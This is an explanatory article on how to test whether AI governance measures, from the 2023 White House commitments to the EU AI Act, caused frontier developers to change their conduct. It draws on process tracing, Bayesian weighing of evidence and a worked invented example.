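# How to Tell Whether AI Governance Measures Changed What Developers Do

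## What counts as a change in behaviour, and why is its cause hard to see?

AI governance is the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments and others try to influence how companies build and release AI. Since 2023, much of it has concerned a small group of developers that train advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An intervention is a measure that outsiders take to change what these developers do. Whether an intervention changed their behaviour is a causal question, and it is harder to answer than whether they have behaved well since. One way to investigate it is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation should have left.

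### The interventions, 2023 to 2026

Interventions fall into four broad kinds: voluntary pledges, summits, safety institutes and laws. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company that breaks such a pledge faces no legal penalty.

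The summits are international meetings of governments and AI companies. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where states and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks (policies on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models), according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Paris hosted the third summit in February 2025 and New Delhi the fourth in February 2026. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a shift in purpose from testing and shared research at Bletchley to growth and investment at New Delhi. Companies still made two voluntary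 commitments at New Delhi, summarised in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). They agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The UK launched the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States set up its own soon after and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026). Such an institute need not have any power to compel developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK created its institute while refraining from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

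Some governance measures are laws that developers must follow. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 53 is an American example.

| Date | Intervention | Kind | Conduct sought from developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
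| July 2023 | White House commitments | Pledge | Test models, protect them from theft, report publicly | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit and UK institute | Summit, institute | Cooperate with governments on testing | UK government |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Summit, pledge | Publish safety frameworks | UK government |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Summit | Report voluntarily under a G7 code of conduct | Brookings |
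| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Summit, pledge | Publish usage data, test in more languages | Nolan |
| May 2026 | CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Institute | Allow evaluation before release | Tanner and colleagues |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary scheme set up by order | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | Tanner and colleagues |
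| August 2026 | EU AI Act transparency rules | Law | Meet legal transparency duties | Tanner and colleagues |

### Three levels of outcome

"Behaviour" can mean several things, which are often confused. The easiest to observe is publication, meaning the frameworks, test results and policies that a developer puts on its website. The second is procedure, meaning what staff routinely do, such as hiring outsiders to attack a model before release or giving a safety institute early access. The most demanding is costly conduct, where a developer fixes a flaw it would otherwise have shipped, delays a model, or withholds it.

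Developers have plainly changed what they publish. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them in that year. There is some evidence of costly conduct too, but less of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second full edition of the same report series that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards takes money and engineering time, though far less than shelving a model would. This does not show whether any outside measure led the companies to add the safeguards.

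A developer's published policies can differ from its conduct. It may publish an elaborate framework that no engineer consults, or hold back a model for a month without announcing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews research that includes the argument that pausing development is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to comply superficially. This is a reason to expect the first kind of gap, and it makes a new document weak evidence of new conduct. Conduct that costs the developer money is better evidence that something influenced it, but the cause may be commercial, since a model that embarrasses its maker also loses customers.

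### Compliance and effect

Suppose a developer has paid outside experts to attack its models before every release since 2022. In 2024 a government invites companies to pledge outside testing. The developer signs, since the pledge requires nothing new of it, and goes on testing as before.

The developer complies perfectly, since compliance is a match between conduct and a promise or rule, whatever caused the match. The effect of the pledge is the difference between what the developer did and the counterfactual, which is what it would have done had nobody offered it the pledge. Here the effect is zero because the developer would have run the same tests.

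Now suppose that in 2025 the finance director proposes cutting the testing budget, the head of policy objects that the company has signed a public pledge, and the budget is kept. The pledge has had an effect, but an outsider sees the same tests as if nobody had proposed the cut. The mechanism, meaning the series of steps by which a cause produces its result, runs from the signature to the objection, the rescued budget and the continued testing. A visible change is therefore neither necessary for an intervention to have had an effect nor proof that it had one.

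The example also contains selection, the tendency of those who join a pledge to be those who already meant to do what it asks. Selection spoils the obvious comparison between signers and non-signers, because the gap between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect of signing on the signers + gap that would have existed without the pledge

We can observe only the left-hand side. If the last term is large, a pledge that did nothing will appear highly effective. This concern applies to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical assessment of AI governance schemes, describes the Seoul signatories as "self-selected participants" and notes that the companies design such commitments themselves.

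Scholars of international treaties met this problem a generation ago. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argued that high compliance may even be a sign that a treaty has little effect. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level of the industry's demand, so states complied almost perfectly without changing what they did. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. They proposed asking how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating that baseline from states' conduct when the treaty was signed,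 or from the trend in the years before, and admitted that either estimate is crude.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, later measured selection by examining a provision of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Signatories did restrict less. But the share of eventual signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% before they signed, and in the last four years before signing their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of states already bound. The Fund also tended to urge states to sign after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain states.

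That conclusion is open to challenge. A state that lifts restrictions to qualify for signature has arguably changed its conduct because of the treaty, even though it did so before signing. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, accepts that selection bias is a real problem but argues that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so proof of selection does not disprove an effect. It also questions von Stein's statistical method.

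### Why comparing companies tells so little

Von Stein's treaty research used 3,100 yearly observations on up to 133 states, and specialists still disagreed about whether treaties change what states do. Anyone who tries the same with AI developers has much less data to work with.

One reason the cause is hard to see is that there are very few developers. For example, six of twelve developers might sign a pledge, and five signers but only two non-signers might then publish a safety framework. Even if signing and publishing were unrelated, a gap at least this favourable to signers would occur by chance about one time in eight. Real pledges may not even leave a usable comparison group, because the organisers try to sign up every major company.

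Interventions also come in clusters. Tanner and colleagues recount that between May and August 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from three developers, President Trump signed the executive order on early access, leaders of the G7 group of large economies met AI executives in France, the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance, and the EU's transparency rules came into force. If a developer revised its release process that September, the timing alone would not show whether it was responding to one of these events, several, or none.

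Developers also copy one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, having developed it with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Standard statistical comparisons assume that what happens to one company doesn't affect the others. Imitation breaks this assumption, so a comparison can understate or overstate the effect of a pledge. It understates the effect when a company that signed nothing copies a signer, because the difference between them shrinks. It overstates the effect when a signer was only copying a competitor, because the change is wrongly attributed to the pledge.

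Secrecy makes these problems worse. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, they awarded a point only where a company had itself published sufficient evidence of the promised conduct. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. The score cannot distinguish companies that may have had poor security from those that may have had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment, so that outsiders could judge whether they would have acted differently without it. Such reports would help, although a company has a stake in how it describes what it would have done otherwise.

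### The dispute over whether summits work

Politicians have mostly declared the summits a success. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted Bletchley, called it "a great success" in the UK government's announcement of the Seoul pledges. After New Delhi, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw spoke of a "grand success", and Madhyamam's *86 nations sign AI Impact Summit declaration* reports the accompanying figures of more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments and over half a million visitors. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, counts 88 endorsements of the final declaration and calls its adoption a "significant milestone".

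Policy institutes have been less enthusiastic. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published while delegates were still in New Delhi, included a prediction that the meeting would probably produce no meaningful international agreement because too many parties had brought too many agendas. But it also said that each gathering had "pushed the needle forward". Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, objected that companies had captured the event while organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argued that the summits' informal structures, and agendas that each host sets afresh, limit their long-term influence on policy.

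These verdicts could all be right about the same week in New Delhi, because they rest on different measures. Vaishnaw counted money and visitors, Chatham House looked for an international agreement, and Alanoca and Okolo considered who took part. None of these measures shows what developers did differently. A summit could push a company to test its models more carefully without producing a treaty, or attract $250 billion without changing any release decision. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, promises to track how far participants have carried out the commitments from each summit. That would come closer to measuring developers' behaviour and would be useful as a record of compliance, but it would not show what participants would have done without those commitments.

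One official claim concerns developers directly. In a statement to the UK Parliament after Bletchley, the government said it had used the months before the summit to encourage leading AI organisations to publish their safety policies. This is a claim about what caused developers to publish, and evidence could support or undermine it. Timing alone can't settle it, because Anthropic's framework appeared two months before the summit, during the period of encouragement the government described, but also two months after Anthropic had signed the White House commitments.

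## How does process tracing test a causal claim?

To choose between the possible explanations of Anthropic's framework, an investigator needs to know what happened inside the company before it published the framework. Process tracing relies on what Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls "diagnostic" evidence, meaning evidence that one explanation makes more likely than another does. An investigator needs detailed knowledge of the company to find it.

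### From a claim to a search

Suppose a developer signs a pledge in March to publish a safety framework by December, and publishes one in November. The claim to test is that the pledge caused the framework.

"The pledge worked" is too vague to test, so the investigator begins by writing out the mechanism step by step. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, recommends drawing an explanation as a row of arrows from cause to outcome, and holds that a theory nobody can draw this way is not yet a theory. For the invented developer the row might be:

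signature → managers set a deadline → staff draft a framework → executives approve it → publication

Each arrow is a smaller causal claim that the investigator can check. If staff had finished the draft in January, two months before the signature, the investigator knows which link in the chain failed. Collier stresses that this work depends on careful description before any inference. For example, an investigator who doesn't know what policies the developer had in February can't say what changed after March.

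Next, the investigator writes down the rival explanations, which must be more specific than a denial of the claim. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, illustrate why with a murder case in which detectives find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove means a lot if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but little if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. "A did not do it" covers both possibilities, so the detectives must decide who else might be guilty before they can judge how likely the glove would be if A were innocent. In the developer's case, one rival explanation might be that large customers refused to buy from a company without a framework.

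The investigator then supposes that each explanation is true in turn and asks what evidence it should have left. If the pledge was the cause, there may be emails about its deadline, and if customers were the cause, there may be letters or draft contracts in which they ask for a framework. It is best to do this before searching, because afterwards investigators can easily persuade themselves that a discovery was just what their favourite explanation predicted. If the search suggests an explanation that nobody had listed, Fairfield and Charman advise adding it and weighing the evidence again with the full set.

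Political scientists weigh the evidence in two ways. The older method sorts it into four kinds of test, and the newer one uses probabilities.

### The four tests

Collier, building on Van Evera, sorts clues into four tests, according to whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing would be enough to establish it.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example for the invented developer |
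|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The chief executive praised the pledge in a speech |
| Hoop | Stays in contention | Ruled out | The framework appeared after the pledge |
| Smoking-gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weakened | An internal memo about the framework names the pledge's deadline |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Complete and candid minutes give the pledge as the only reason |

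Collier takes examples from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse has vanished and its trainer, John Straker, is dead. A bill in Straker's pocket for expensive women's clothing hints at a financial motive for interfering with the horse, but it is only a straw in the wind. A suspect named Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test, which keeps him under suspicion without showing that he is guilty. Somebody had drugged a dish of curried mutton to put the stable boy to sleep. The dish is a smoking gun because it came from Straker's household, so the plot must have begun there. Doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can be as decisive.

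Collier warns against treating the categories of test as rigid. Simpson is timid, and the killer struck a savage blow. An investigator who assumes that no timid person could strike such a blow will treat this as a failed hoop test and rule Simpson out, but one who thinks it merely unlikely has only a straw in the wind. Dates raise the same problem in AI governance. If a framework came out before a pledge, the dates rule out the pledge as a cause only if companies never act in anticipation of a promise they are still negotiating. Some of the states in von Stein's research may have acted early in this way.

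Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains the tests in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. An explanation must pass a hoop test to be true, so failing eliminates it, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm an explanation, but failing does not eliminate it.

Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others, and that passing a harder one lends a claim more support. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women had relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, Kerala's women should have had relatively high rates of literacy and survival, and they did. Such rates were unusual for an Indian state, so passing this test lent the argument real support. Passing a test that almost any case would pass lends almost no support, as with finding that the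 invented developer employed people who could write a framework. Smoking-gun tests vary too, and failing one weakens a claim more when the evidence it looks for is common. If the developer's staff mention outside commitments in most of their planning memos, the lack of any mention in the memos about this framework counts against the pledge as a cause.

The same logic lets an investigator use evidence about the middle of a causal chain to test the whole chain. Suppose the framework could not have appeared without a dedicated drafting team, and executives would not have created the team without the pledge. Then the framework would not have appeared without the pledge. Mahoney points out that claims about single links are often easier to establish, because their causes and effects are close together in time. But the argument fails if either link is false, for example if a single employee could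 have written the framework in a spare month.

Evidence about companies rarely supports links that firm. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew an earlier description of the tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency, calling those words "too categorical". Investigators never see all the evidence, they may misread what they see, and an explanation nobody has considered may fit better. Bennett concludes that we can never be completely certain that an explanation is true or that it is false.

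### Bayes' rule in odds form

The alternative is to replace passing and failing with degrees of support. Bennett does this with a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. For two competing explanations, its simplest form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly the investigator favours the claim over its rival before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds express the same thing afterwards. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75% if there are only two possibilities. The likelihood ratio is:

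likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 supports the rival, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Bennett illustrates a smoking-gun test with an explanation that starts with a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the ratio is 4. Finding the evidence raises the odds to 8 to 3, a probability of 73%. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%, because the evidence was unlikely to turn up even if the explanation was true. This is a smoking-gun test because finding the evidence changes the probability much more than failing to find it does.

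The four tests differ in how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true and fairly likely if it is false. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is fairly unlikely if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false. In a doubly decisive test, the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true and almost impossible if it is false. In a straw-in-the-wind test, the two probabilities are close together. There are no sharp boundaries between the tests, which explains why Collier's categories seemed to overlap.

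The rule also corrects the common mistake of counting every fact that fits a claim as support for it. Suppose the developer published its framework on the day of an international summit. That date fits the claim that the pledge caused the framework, but it fits better with the explanation that the company had long planned to publish and chose the day for publicity. The likelihood ratio for the claim against that explanation is then below 1, so the date makes the claim less probable even though the two are consistent.

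Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios on a logarithmic scale, which they call the weight of evidence and measure in decibels:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself" (Good, in *Weight of Evidence*). Evidence worth 10 decibels multiplies the odds on the claim by 10, 20 decibels by 100 and 30 decibels by 1,000, while 3 decibels roughly double them. Negative decibels count against the claim. An investigator can add up the weights of successive clues instead of multiplying the odds each time.

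Fairfield and Charman chose decibels partly because people know them from sound. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, the difference between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation, as decisive evidence for one explanation over another. By that standard, Bennett's smoking gun, at 6 decibels, is noticeable but far from decisive. I. J. Good thought 1 decibel was about the smallest change in belief that a person could reliably quantify.

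### A worked example: the date and the memo

The invented developer illustrates the arithmetic. For now, customer demand is the only alternative to the pledge as an explanation for the framework. The investigator checks whether the framework came out after the pledge and whether any internal memo about the framework names the pledge's deadline.

If the pledge caused the framework, the framework almost certainly came after the pledge. The probability is 0.95 rather than 1 because the company might have published early, while it was still negotiating the pledge. If customers caused the framework, it could as easily have come before the pledge as after it, so the probability that it came after is 0.50.

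The memo is harder to find. Even if the pledge was the cause, the probability of finding it is only 0.30, because staff may never have written it or the investigator may never see it. If the company was responding to customers, the probability is 0.01, because staff would have had little reason to mention the pledge's deadline in a memo. Both figures assume the investigator already knows that the framework came after the pledge.

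| What the investigator finds | Probability if the pledge caused the framework | Probability if customers did | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework dated after the pledge | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | +2.8 |
| Framework dated before the pledge | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | −10.0 |
| Memo found | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | +14.8 |
| Memo not found | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | −1.5 |

The date is a hoop test because failing it divides the odds that the causal claim is true by ten, while passing it less than doubles them. The memo is a smoking gun because finding it multiplies the odds by 30, while not finding it lowers them by only 29%.

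Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the pledge was the cause, or a probability of 20%. Learning that the framework came after the pledge raises the probability to 32%, and finding the memo as well raises it to 93%. In rounded decibels, the starting odds and the two findings add up to −6 + 3 + 15 = 12. If the investigator searches for the memo and doesn't find it, the probability instead falls from 32% to 25%, slightly above the initial 20%.

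The result depends on the prior probability. With even odds at the outset, the same two clues would lead to a 98% probability that the pledge had mattered. A reader who started at 1% would end at 37%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that an investigator could give each explanation an equal prior, repeat the calculation with different priors, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Readers who disagree about the prior may still agree on how much the memo should change their estimates.

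With less access to the company, failing to find the memo is weaker evidence, but finding it is just as strong. An outsider might have only a tenth of the investigator's chance of seeing the memo if it exists. Both probabilities would then fall by a factor of ten, to 0.03 and 0.001. Finding the memo would still multiply the odds by 30, but not finding it would multiply them by 0.97, which barely changes them. So an outsider who has seen no sign that a pledge influenced a secretive company has learned almost nothing about whether it did.

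The memo is strong evidence mainly because its probability under the rival explanation is only 0.01, the smallest number in the table. If that probability were 0.05, the likelihood ratio would fall from 30 to 6. The probability also depends on which rival the investigator considers. Suppose the developer had already decided to publish a framework and chose the pledge's deadline only as a convenient launch date. A memo that names the deadline would then be quite likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.25, and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, or less than 1 decibel. In that case, the pledge might have affected when the company published, but not whether it did. To separate these explanations, the investigator would need other evidence, such as dated drafts that show whether work on the framework began before the company knew of the pledge.

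Combining both rivals into "the pledge did not cause it" would hide the problem. If the two were equally plausible, the combined probability of the memo would be 0.13 and the ratio 2.3. If customer demand were nine times as plausible as a timed launch, the ratio would be 8.8. The ratio changes, even though the memo is the same, because it depends on the investigator's opinion of the rivals. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on comparing the claim with each named rival separately.

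Weak clues can also add up. Five clues that each double the odds together multiply them by 32, slightly more than the memo does. But this holds only if each clue adds new information.

### Statements and shared sources

Much of the evidence in process tracing consists of what people say. Fairfield and Charman argue that an investigator who hears a statement has learned only that the source made it, and should ask how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. They imagine a presidential adviser who tells a researcher that a pension reform passed because the president's appeals to the public put pressure on the legislature. The adviser would gladly say this if it were true, but might well say it too if the president's chief of staff had bribed legislators. The statement is weak evidence even if the adviser is usually honest, because bribery would give the adviser a motive to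 mislead. Researchers should ask the same question about a developer's announcement that it published a framework to honour its commitments.

Shared sources cause a different error. Suppose the investigator has found the memo and then finds a news story reporting that the pledge drove the framework. Taken alone, the story might also have a likelihood ratio of 30. Multiplying the two ratios gives 900, or almost 30 decibels, which Fairfield and Charman would regard as decisive. But if the reporter's only source was a leaked copy of the memo, this calculation counts the same information twice.

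The correct rule for two clues, under any explanation, is:

probability of both clues = probability of clue A × probability of clue B given clue A

A reporter who had the memo would write much the same story whether the pledge or the customers had moved the company. Given the memo, the story is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the total stays at 30. If the doubtful investigator starts at 20% and counts the date as before, the mistaken calculation gives a probability of 99.8%, while the correct one gives 93%. Bennett states the general principle that a clue wholly determined by another gives no further reason to change one's mind.

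The overlap is often only partial. Interviewing the memo's author might add something, since the investigator can ask questions and watch for hesitation. But an author who gave the pledge's deadline as a misleading reason in the memo would probably repeat it in the interview. If the author would confirm the pledge's role with probability 0.8 when it was the true cause and 0.4 when it was not, a confirmation doubles the odds that the pledge was the cause. The total is then 60, or about 18 decibels.

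Two clues can overlap even if the one found first could not have influenced the one found second. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December and then finds the same story in a newspaper article from May. The interview cannot have affected the article, but the informant may have read it, so the researcher should be less surprised by the article than she would have been before the interview. The usual advice to consult independent sources is therefore sound but incomplete. How far one source supports another depends on where each got its information, and that may differ from one explanation to the next.

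Fairfield and Charman recommend merging similar statements from similar sources into a single clue. For example, ten news reports based on one company announcement would count as one clue.

### A published application: Chile's 2005 tax reform

Fairfield and Charman tried the whole procedure on a case from Fairfield's research on taxation in Latin America. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax break for the owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition held a majority in the senate and had resisted abolition for years, but this time it voted in favour. A presidential election was under way, and Catholic bishops had made inequality a prominent issue by denouncing it. When the opposition's candidate, Lavín, blamed the government for inequality, President Lagos publicly challenged the opposition to abolish the tax break within a day.

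Fairfield's explanation is that this "equity appeal", coming in a close race, made the opposition afraid of losing votes. The analysis compares it with three rivals:

- **Institutions.** Chile's stable party system encourages parties to cooperate, so the opposition would have agreed without the challenge.
- **Core constituency.** The opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before, because a 1998 reform had closed the tax break to newcomers and the stock of eligible shares was shrinking.
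- **Median voter.** Parties that compete for votes adopt whatever benefits the voter in the middle, so the challenge made no difference.

Fairfield and Charman assessed six clues against each rival. Much of the evidence came from Fairfield's fieldwork in Chile, which included 216 interviews. The table shows, in decibels, how strongly each clue favours the equity appeal.

| Clue | Against institutions | Against core constituency | Against median voter |
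|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments had considered abolition several times and dropped it because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance ministry official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business about abolition had failed a few years before | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser to the right reported that its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A newspaper close to the right reported that Lavín's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
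| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| **Total** | **156** | **133** | **115** |

The history of failed attempts shows why each rival explanation needs its own column. If institutions produced agreement in 2005, they should also have produced it in the 1990s, because they had not changed in between. But the same history hardly counts against the core-constituency explanation, since the shares might not have dwindled far enough until 2005. The failed talks with business did damage that explanation, because business had still been defending the tax break only a few years earlier and a sudden loss of interest after that was implausible. The adviser's remark about losing votes doesn't help distinguish the equity appeal from the median-voter explanation, because both involve fear of the voters.

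The deputy's statement comes closest to a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman put its probability at only 5% if the equity appeal was the true cause, because politicians seldom admit that an opponent forced them to act. They put it at 0.005% if institutions were the cause, because the deputy would then have had no reason to invent an embarrassing story. The testimony of Lagos and the official is much weaker evidence. A president has an incentive to take credit for a reform whatever caused it, and so does a minister who has hosted an AI summit. Fairfield and Charman also counted the two men's statements as one piece of evidence, because colleagues in government would have discussed the reform and come to share an account of it. They did the same with three articles from one newspaper.

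Fairfield's 2013 analysis of the same case, which used the four tests, treated the government's testimony as strong support and the earlier failures to abolish the tax break as weak support. Once the rival explanations were named, that order was almost reversed. The government's testimony became the least informative clue overall, and the failures were among the clues most damaging to at least two of the rivals.

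Fairfield and Charman tested how much the conclusion depended on its starting point by imagining a sceptic who gave the equity appeal an initial probability of 0.0003%, 50 decibels behind each rival. After all six clues, the sceptic would favour the equity appeal by 65 decibels over its nearest competitor, the median-voter explanation. Fairfield and Charman then weakened the evidence by cutting the strong likelihood ratios by a factor of 50 and discounting the government's testimony. For a reader who started with even odds, this reduced the equity appeal's lead over the median-voter explanation from 115 decibels to about 40. That lead would persuade most readers, but the sceptic would still prefer the median-voter explanation by about 10 decibels.

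Fairfield and Charman also checked their numbers by going through the clues in a different order, which should make no difference to the result. At first, some of their probabilities disagreed by several orders of magnitude, which shows how rough the numbers are. They adjusted both sets of figures until the two matched. Whether such numbers mean anything precise is disputed, but their size still matters. An error of 20 decibels would leave the equity appeal far ahead in the Chilean case, but it would more than cancel the 15 decibels that the invented memo provides.

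The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the challenge might have worked only because wealthy shareholders had less to lose by then. To allow for that, they would have had to add the combination as a fifth hypothesis and judge every clue against it too. An AI developer may likewise act for several reasons at once, such as keeping a pledge, satisfying customers and matching competitors.

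## What else could explain the change?

The rival explanations in the Chilean case came from standard theories of how political parties behave. AI governance is too young to have comparable theories, but eight rival explanations are plausible enough to check whenever someone credits an intervention with changing a developer's conduct. TASO's *Process Tracing*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, suggests checking whether a list like this has missed a whole category of explanation, such as the use of power, institutional constraints or social norms. Investigators who quickly find decisive evidence against one rival can drop it and spend their time on the others.

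### Eight rivals and the traces they leave

| Rival explanation | Expect if true | Do not expect if true | Most telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had already planned the change | Drafts, budgets and job adverts from before the intervention | A sudden start to the work afterwards | A near-final draft older than the company's first knowledge of the intervention |
| It copied a competitor | Staff notes on the competitor's policy, similar wording | Work that began before the competitor published | An unusual feature that the competitor's policy contains and the intervention's text does not |
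| Customers, insurers or investors wanted it | Questionnaires, contract drafts, board papers | Equal effort on products that do not concern them | A contract that makes the change a condition of sale, cover or funding |
| An incident or a jump in model ability forced it | An incident report or alarming test result shortly before | The same change for much weaker models | The change covers only the models or flaws concerned |
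| Staff or public pressure forced it | Petitions, resignations, press coverage | A change that the company keeps quiet | A concession on a demand that the intervention did not include |
| It was preparing for a different law | Legal advice on that law, use of its definitions | An unchanged timetable after lawmakers postpone that law | The company moves its deadline when lawmakers move theirs |
| It relabelled old practice | New titles and documents | New staff, spending or tests | Engineers' instructions are the same before and after |
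| Developers wrote the rule to fit themselves | Company submissions that anticipate the rule | New duties that the company had opposed | The rule's distinctive wording appears first in a developer's own document |

Only a draft written before anyone approached the company about the intervention shows that the company had already planned the change. That approach may come months before any public announcement. For example, a draft from the months before the Bletchley summit could be a response to the British government's encouragement to publish.

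Commercial pressure from a customer should mainly affect the products that customer buys. A bank that buys a model for its own staff has reason to demand security tests of that product, but little reason to care about the developer's free chatbot. If the developer tests both, the bank's demand explains only part of the change. The influence of insurers and investors is harder to separate from that of an intervention, because they worry about the whole company and may themselves be responding to a new law. Employees can also cite an outside measure to win an argument inside the company. In the earlier example of the testing budget, the head of policy saved the tests by citing the pledge, but an investigator with a poor record of that meeting might attribute the outcome to staff pressure alone.

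A single document may respond to several laws. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It published the document on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major developer had yet done the same. The timing suggests that Anthropic published that month because of SB 53, but it is weak evidence of where the content came from. According to Anthropic, much of the content was an "evolution of practices" it had followed for years, which suggests that it relabelled some existing practices. However, a company might say this even if the law had forced many changes, because it makes the company look responsible without being told. Comparing the document with the company's earlier policies would be more informative.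 Laws that don't specifically concern AI may also play a part. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, notes that existing law on privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and competition can advance such work.

Developers keep most of their records private, so evidence for a rival explanation may exist where outsiders can't see it. López and Bowers (2023), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, suggest a way to allow for this. Suppose two interviews favour the claim that a pledge caused a framework. Their method is to imagine an urn that holds those two items and three unseen ones that fit the rival explanation, giving the rival a majority of one. If every item is equally easy to find, an investigator who draws two at random gets both of the favourable ones one time in ten. López and Bowers call this figure conservative because a larger majority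 for the rival would make the result less likely. With ten unseen items, it would happen only one time in 66.

But companies choose what to disclose. If the favourable items are each three times as easy to find as the others, the chance rises from one in ten to one in three, and the two interviews become weak evidence. López and Bowers recommend testing how much a result depends on this bias.

### Copying between developers

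Copying is unusually well documented, partly because Anthropic wrote in a later version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it hoped the policy would serve as a "prototype for other companies". Anthropic (2026) later stated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and credited its own policy with encouraging them.

Copying would produce this order of events, but so could a common cause, such as the White House commitments, which all three companies had signed, or the British government's encouragement. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its competitors followed its lead. An unusual feature that the frameworks shared and no government had requested would be better evidence of copying. The investigator would still need to find out where the feature came from, because METR, which helped Anthropic develop its policy,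 might have given several companies the same advice.

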